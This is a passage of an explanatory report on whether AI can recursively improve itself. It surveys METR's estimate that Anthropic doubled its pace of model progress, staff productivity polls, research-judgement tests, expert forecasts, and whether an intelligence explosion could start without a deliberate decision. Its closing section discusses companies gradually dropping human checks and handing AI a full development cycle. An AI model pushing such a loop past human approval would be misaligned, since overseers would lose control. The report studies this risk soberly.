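They prove that, in their formal model, a program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program, and that a self-contained program able to rewrite all of itself must include a description of itself and a way to interpret that description. But they also show that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement, so a program that can reach every other program may still be unable to find a better one. Their claim about a threshold for sustained self-improvement remains a conjecture.

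Some argue that present language models have only partial self-knowledge. An agent can rewrite the software around its model but not the model itself, whose billions of numbers are more than it can read at once. When a model describes its own uncertainty, it may just be imitating how people talk about theirs. Studies disagree about whether models can predict their own behaviour better than an outside model can.

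All this may matter for a single program that has to improve itself in isolation, but it matters much less for an AI company. There, as Burtsev and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) both point out, the improvement loop includes people and computers as well as the model. This wider system already contains a description of itself, because the company stores the model's parameters and all the training code. The company can also train a better model without anyone understanding what the parameters mean, much as Chalmers argued about human-level AI.

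The evidence for the threshold also has a simpler explanation. Jiang Zhang and colleagues point to studies in which language models that revised their own answers soon stopped improving or got worse, but such models often have no reliable way to check whether an answer is right. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a model with the same limited self-knowledge and kept improving for much longer because outside tests checked each change. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the outside tests the same and varying how much of its own workings a program can read and change.

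## Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research

The feedback loop at an AI company involves people, chips and models. Staff use the current models to help build the next ones. Nobody can rerun the past year without AI to see how much slower research would have been, so researchers estimate the effect from benchmark scores, code, staff surveys and small tests. Most of the detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic.

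### METR's investigation of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most thorough study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

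METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

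METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the present acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7. METR calls the 80% very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

It states with more confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic kept adding training compute, but at no faster a rate than before.

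AI still served mainly as an assistant. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more information.

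### How far to trust the doubling

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an economist would need to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Chan and Huamani quote him explaining that the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

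A large acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in research inputs, because ideas get harder to find. Mowshowitz notes that the METR team did not expect such an acceleration, but most who worked on the project came to believe in it after seeing the data. METR was in a good position to judge, though one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

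The figure of 1.9 also depends on choices about the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's early models may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, to explain the 1.4.

The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, then raised it to 1.9 because of three unreleased models it finished training between July and October. Someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump in the spring of 2026 and then returned to its old pace.

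The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates were still rising, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use.

The index also has the same problem of scale as chess ratings, because nobody knows whether a point near the top represents as much real improvement as a point near the bottom. METR's result is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence of the exact multiple.

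### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing how dangerous its models are. One threshold it watches for is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In its August 2026 public report, Anthropic described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the acceleration could plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

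The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so which side of the threshold Anthropic was on makes no important difference to the loop. But most readers would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well short of a doubling. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

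METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, staff answering informal polls on the company's messaging system put the gain from its most capable internal model at about 12 times on average. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

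METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, employees answered with little effort, and speeding up one person's work is not the same as speeding up the whole company. Someone who finishes a task in a twelfth of the time may still have to wait for an experiment to run or for a colleague to review the result.

It is also unclear what employees think they are being asked. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings of a fourfold gain:

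- The company would be equally happy to have no AI but staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
- It would be equally happy to have no AI but four times as many staff of the same quality.
- The work that staff did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.

Being four times as fast at everything is the most valuable of these, because extra staff get in one another's way. A fourfold gain on last week's work may be worth much less, since people choose different work when they have AI. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have paid anyone to spend four years on it, so AI didn't save the company four years of its most important research.

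Redwood Research also offers a rough formula for how much faster staff would affect AI progress. It assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of progress and growth in training compute for the other third, and that only the algorithms benefit from faster staff:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × (speed of staff)^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below 1 because the chips for experiments stay the same. The formula gives these results:

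| Speed of staff, compared with no AI | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's best guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (the March poll) | About 1.75 times |
| 5.3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times (the October polls) | 2.9 times |

If the October polls measured the speed of staff in this strict sense, they would put Anthropic near the top of METR's range. METR attributes a factor of about 1.7 to AI, which corresponds to staff working about 3.5 times as fast. So METR's finding could be right even if employees exaggerate their gains several times over. However, the exponent of 0.55 is only a guess. With an exponent of 0.3, a fourfold gain in staff speed would speed up progress by about a third, and with 0.7 it would double the speed of progress.

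People often overestimate how much AI helps them. In an experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and found some evidence of a speed-up. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026, but considers the data very weak because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and because it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

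Staff surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. In February 2026 Anthropic relied partly on a survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but in May criticised the survey evidence, because the sample was too small, the questions were badly framed and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's most important criticism was that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

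### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase as of May 2026. Before the company introduced its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much research has sped up. If Claude writes 80% of the code but people spend as long checking it as they once spent writing it, the work goes no faster. The eightfold rise in lines of code is more informative, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it ignores the quality of the code.

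Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and that coding is only part of the job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Such a conclusion can follow from a simple economic model. If coding accounts for a share c of a researcher's useful work, and the researcher keeps spending the same proportion of time on coding, producing eight times as much code raises research output by a factor of 8^c. Output doubles if c is one third, but rises by only about half if c is one fifth. If each unit of research instead needs a fixed amount of code, researchers could use eight times as much code only by doing eight times as much research.

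The assumption about quality is the weakest part of the argument. An AI agent's code can be longer than necessary, or pass its tests and still be unsuitable. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by May. If so, Kwa's assumption has become more realistic, though equally good code can still be longer than necessary.

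### Tests of research work

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

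The models can be compared fairly because they all start from the same code. But the speed-up depends on how much that code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up in real training. Gains can be much smaller when engineers have already worked hard on the code. For example, AlphaEvolve's changes cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The test also suits AI very well because it has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can calculate.

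Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The baseline was the weak model's own score, and the ceiling was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these scores in about a week. A group of Claude agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%.

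The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working normal hours would have put in about 80 hours in a week, so the agents had roughly ten times as much working time. This makes the comparison less direct than the figures of 97% and 23% suggest, though the result is no less useful to a company, because $18,000 is cheap for a research project.

People also chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The winning method did not work as well on full-sized models, a common problem with small experiments.

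### Research judgement

The most important question is whether AI can choose research directions as well as it follows them. Anthropic says that people are still better than AI at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

To measure progress on this, the company picked 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each of these moments, the researcher had taken a step that led the work off course. The company showed various models only the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

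The best model in November 2025, Opus 4.5, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Every case behind the 64% was one where a researcher had gone wrong, so the figure doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The real mix of the two kinds of decision is unknown, but if it were half and half, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher 42% of the time. The judge may also favour suggestions that sound like its own, although this should affect comparisons between Claude models less than comparisons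 between Claude and people.

These next steps are also small decisions within a project that someone has already chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested a larger kind of judgement by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that human judges would do so 77% of the time.

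Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but that apparently didn't help them on this test.

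*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may themselves be wrong about which research will succeed. It also covers safety research, where good results are harder to recognise than a faster training run. A model could therefore do badly on it and still be good at choosing experiments that make models more capable. But of the measurements here, it comes closest to testing what a research director does, and AI's progress on it does not resemble the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold.

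Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it is poor at judging which directions to pursue. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company thinks choosing directions is less than a tenth of the work. If it is 5%, and AI does the rest almost instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast with people still choosing the directions.

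That would be an extraordinary change, but it has a limit, which is lower if other human work also stays slow. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and it now has Claude check every change first. It calculated that such a check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. For the acceleration to continue past the limit, AI would also have to take over more and more of the judgement. The next-step test suggests that AI has begun to do this for small decisions, but *TASTE* shows no sign of it for large ones.

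### Figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss fell greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model has a still lower loss.

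This fits with a recent acceleration at a second company, but it is weaker evidence than METR's. Loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, which produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it. The curve also doesn't show whether the improvement came from AI systems doing research, better human ideas or larger training runs.

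OpenAI's data on tokens and experiments, which Naam used, are closer to a measure of AI's contribution, and they suggest a much smaller contribution than Anthropic's polls do. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Google DeepMind's results with AlphaEvolve measure the value of individual improvements, so they can't be compared with METR's estimate for a whole company.

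### Why a doubling could come from a loop that dies out

A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration on its own can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose that every 1% of progress from other sources, such as new chips and human ideas, lets AI contribute another 0.4%. That 0.4% makes AI better, so it contributes another 0.16%, and so on. The total is 1%/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7%.

METR's figures imply an effect of that size. So a loop with a strength of only 0.4, well below the threshold of 1, could explain AI's entire contribution at Anthropic, once its effects have had time to build up. With such a loop, progress would die away if the supply of new chips and human ideas stopped. But a loop with a strength above 1 could look the same in its first few rounds, before the growth became obvious.

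If Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 is right, the loop would multiply progress by only 1.1 to 1.25. Either the loop at Anthropic is stronger than he calculated, or much of AI's contribution came from something else.

The most likely candidate is spending on chips. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this includes the effect of running more AI, which companies do partly by buying chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's AI workforce grew tenfold in a year, twofold from more efficient software and fivefold from extra chips. Only the twofold increase is feedback from better AI. The rest of the growth would stop if the company stopped adding chips.

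Training compute also kept growing throughout the period. Redwood Research assumes that this growth used to supply a third of progress. If it still supplies the same amount, a doubling of the total rate of progress means that algorithms are now improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If Anthropic stopped adding training compute, progress would initially continue at about 1.7 times its old rate. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if that rate then kept rising without new chips or staff.

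One year of faster progress can't settle whether it would, since the difference would show only over the next few model generations.

Settling the question sooner would require figures that outsiders don't have, especially how much each new model added to a company's research with a given number of chips. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and how much of their research AI performs. If several companies did this for successive models, economists could separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more AI.

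## What researchers and forecasters say

AI companies keep those figures private, so many people rely on expert opinion. Researchers and forecasters have answered many questions about self-improving AI since 2016, but hardly any are about whether somebody could start an intelligence explosion. Most are about whether one is possible, how likely it would be once AI can do nearly all research, or when AI will reach some level of ability.

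### Interviews with 25 researchers

The most detailed study is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025, they interviewed seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

The researchers invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They deliberately included critics, but many participants already had an interest in the subject. The study therefore gives a good picture of the range of views among such people, but it is a poor guide to how common each view is among AI researchers in general.

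The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion or doubted parts of the idea, what milestones to look for, and how worried they were. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), all but two of the 25 participants said that automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

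The paper reports that two of its 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though it also says that all but one accepted the possibility of autonomous improvement. Neither figure shows how many thought an explosion could follow. Sixteen voiced doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, so at least 14 had such doubts without clearly dismissing recursive self-improvement.

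The researchers also defined an intelligence explosion in two ways, as exponential growth in AI capabilities and as "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". A person could easily accept the first but not the second.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their most common reasons were that it would make other risks worse and that society would adapt too slowly. This judgement is about how bad the consequences could be, so someone could share it and still think an intelligence explosion unlikely. The interviewers defined the technology broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". A later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), uses a stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs a more powerful version of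 itself.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. University researchers more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Participants offered several explanations. Company researchers had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, while academics remembered decades of broken promises. One participant said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers also tend to leave universities for AI companies, which have a financial reason to impress investors. Twenty-five interviews can't show how much each explanation matters. Small differences between groups deserve little weight because Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the transcripts for these comparisons and one person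 identified the themes.

### A question that AI Impacts asked three times

AI Impacts, a research group, put the question to a much larger and less self-selected group in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% (2,778 people) replied, and 299 of them answered the question on the intelligence explosion argument.

The argument is that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", better AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. In under five years, this effect "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster", or more than ten times as fast. Respondents were asked how likely they found this argument "to be broadly correct".

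The answers had hardly changed since the first round in 2016, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports.

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

The median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Opinion about timing changed much more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast in 2023 gave even odds that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, before most people had used ChatGPT, the date was 2060. A year of rapid progress apparently persuaded researchers that the starting conditions would arrive sooner, but didn't change their view of how strong the feedback would be.

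The word "could" makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone who is sure that the loop could speed up technology tenfold but doubts that it would might reasonably choose either end of the scale. The question is also about technology in general, so a researcher who expected AI software to improve explosively while factories and drug trials stayed slow might answer "unlikely".

AI Impacts asked other respondents directly how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after machines surpass humans at every task. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Grace and colleagues seem right to conclude that the typical respondent doesn't expect a rapid acceleration but takes the possibility seriously. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran another round in 2024, and the results are still to come.

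### Forecasting panels

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in general forecasting, estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The study's measure of progress combined larger training runs with better algorithms.

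The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. When asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The participants therefore disagreed about both when AI would meet the main starting condition and what would happen afterwards.

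METR calls the results only suggestive because so few people took part. Even a correct forecast of a threefold acceleration would not settle whether an intelligence explosion could be started. By the arithmetic used earlier for Anthropic, a loop with a strength of two thirds would triple the progress from other sources but would die out without it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, METR's partner in the pilot, also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts disagreed widely, and each was very uncertain.

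The Forecasting Research Institute designed one round of questions, in November and December 2025, around AI that improves AI. But the questions were about indirect signs of this, such as coding scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

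If AI automated its own research in the next few years and set off an intelligence explosion, AGI by this definition should follow soon afterwards. The median of 2050 suggests that the typical expert expects slower automation, a weaker feedback loop, or both, though the answers don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Some of the newest surveys cover researchers' worries and preferences. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey of over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries about what worried them most about AI, and says their answers were valuable for reasons other than prediction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which over half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can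 favour slowing or stopping development whether they think an intelligence explosion has begun or just can't rule one out.

### Forecasts with dates

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there is about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He gives a 30% chance for 2027.

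Like his company, Clark argues that most AI research is methodical engineering, and he thinks AI is already very good at that kind of work. He is less sure that AI can produce creative ideas, so he doesn't expect the event sooner. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the present approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency.

His forecast is about autonomy. He thinks even fairly uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly than AI with new ideas, so the event he forecasts could happen without an intelligence explosion. If someone accepts his 60% but gives only a 30% chance that the resulting loop would sustain itself, they would put the chance of a self-sustaining loop starting this way by the end of 2028 at 18%.

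The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year, also predict an earlier milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the forecasters puts the chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 at 60%, down from the forecasting model's 70% to account for factors the model omits.

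A simpler calculation in the update assumes that AI now makes coders twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. That gain has to grow from 1 to 19 to reach a twentyfold speed-up, roughly the level of an Automated Coder. This takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The current twofold speed-up is a guess, based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff.

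In September 2026 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a joint assessment, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They describe a coherent path to a software-driven explosion but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They believe the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They don't give a probability. Agreement among employees of rival companies is notable, but people who doubted the subject was urgent would have had little reason to sign.

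### What each question tests

Most of these questions test something weaker than the claim that a particular actor could start an explosion by a known method.

| Question | What it tests | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI improve itself recursively? (Field and colleagues) | Whether the loop is possible | 2 of 25 clearly said no |
| Is the explosion argument broadly correct? (AI Impacts) | How likely an explosion is once AI does nearly all research | 29% above even, 47% below |
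| Will AI progress triple in speed before 2029? (METR) | How likely a large acceleration is, self-sustaining or not | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Will AI be able to train its successor alone by the end of 2028? (Clark) | How likely a starting condition is | 60% |
| Could AI replace human coders by January 2030 if companies went as fast as they could? (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) | Whether a starting condition is feasible | 60%, from one forecaster |
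| Has AI's contribution passed the threshold? (Chan and colleagues) | Whether an explosion has begun | Not yet |

The Automated Coder forecast comes closest to measuring feasibility, because it sets aside whether governments or companies will choose to slow down. AI Impacts similarly asked when particular tasks would be feasible for AI, and told respondents to count a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year "if they chose to". In 2023, respondents gave even odds that AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years. These questions cover only the conditions for starting an intelligence explosion, not those for sustaining it.

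Despite their near-agreement, the 25 interviewees therefore differ widely on whether anyone knows how to automate AI research. A company researcher who sees a clear path thinks that the method is largely known and that only engineering remains. An academic who expects to need a conceptual breakthrough may agree that self-improvement is possible, but thinks that nobody yet knows how to achieve it. Either might also doubt that self-improvement would sustain itself once started.

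People disagree even about whether the process has begun. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the current use of AI in research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see something more mundane. Both groups may agree about what AI is doing. Recursive self-improvement in the weak sense is plainly under way, but that doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself.

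### How far to trust the forecasters

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents have already solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. The panel also expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

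Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than has occurred. Progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, according to its authors' calculations. Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows them generally moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their forecasts are probably not independent, so a large number of them adds less evidence than it seems to.

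Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts more than several years of news. AI Impacts' respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same.

The experts' forecasting record is a reason to expect the starting conditions sooner than the surveys suggest. It is much weaker evidence about whether a self-improvement loop would sustain itself, because nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions. Researchers can also publish in machine learning without studying diminishing returns or the supply of chips for experiments. Still, few of the interviewees dismissed self-improvement, which suggests that the field knows of no simple proof against it.

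One interviewee, a researcher at a large technology company, would take an explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. The evidence on this is mixed. On *TASTE*, the test with pairs of safety proposals, the newest models did no better than chance. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. A company trying to make training cheaper can check most of its results, so it might make a lot of progress with that kind of judgement alone.

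## Whether starting it would take a decision

An intelligence explosion could start without anyone deciding to start one, if ordinary choices about how to use AI in research can carry the feedback loop past its threshold. AI companies already use AI in their research and give it a little more of the work every month. Much of the argument about AI assumes instead that somebody will choose the moment, as Fermi chose when his nuclear pile became self-sustaining.

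### Sudden and gradual starts

Some steps towards an intelligence explosion would be hard to take by accident. One is handing a full development cycle to AI, so that models choose the experiments, train a successor and put it to work without waiting for approval. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, so someone would have to agree to give up that control.

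A developer could also commit computing power to AI research suddenly. In a joint assessment in September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors estimated that once models can do expert-level research, one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers (reported in Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). The developer would still have to choose how many chips to give that workforce. If it moved half its chips from serving customers to research in one week, research effort could jump even though the models had improved smoothly.

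*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) is a well-known statement of the gradual view. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He thinks the singularity happens "bit by bit", and people get used to each new wonder before the next arrives. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, makes a more modest version of the point in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). He says people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. By September 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised.

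An article from the University of Sydney rejects Altman's later claim that the singularity is already here, because Vinge's term requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. Even if the singularity isn't here yet, Altman could still be right that nobody will notice a starting point.

Suppose the loop at some company has a strength of 0.4, the figure that would explain METR's findings at Anthropic. Each month the company adopts slightly better tools, gives its agents slightly longer tasks and drops a few human checks, and the strength rises by 0.02. It reaches 1 after 30 months, though the company's decisions in that last month would look much like those of the month before. Progress would already be very fast by then, since a loop with a strength of 0.9 eventually multiplies progress from other sources tenfold.

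Deciding to start the process isn't enough to start it either. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes trying a tiny version as an ordinary user. He asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did this from a single prompt and improved the new model when he asked, but the new model was far less capable than the AI that had built it. He points out that anyone can start a so-called self-improvement process that makes no real progress.

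The sudden view is probably right about autonomy, because people have to hand it over, and the gradual view is probably right about the strength of the loop, because nobody sets it directly. Even a gradual start would depend on many decisions, because someone has to allocate the chips for every large training run. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in 2026, and in September its largest planned run was reportedly still on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Companies can therefore interrupt the process at many points if they see a reason to.

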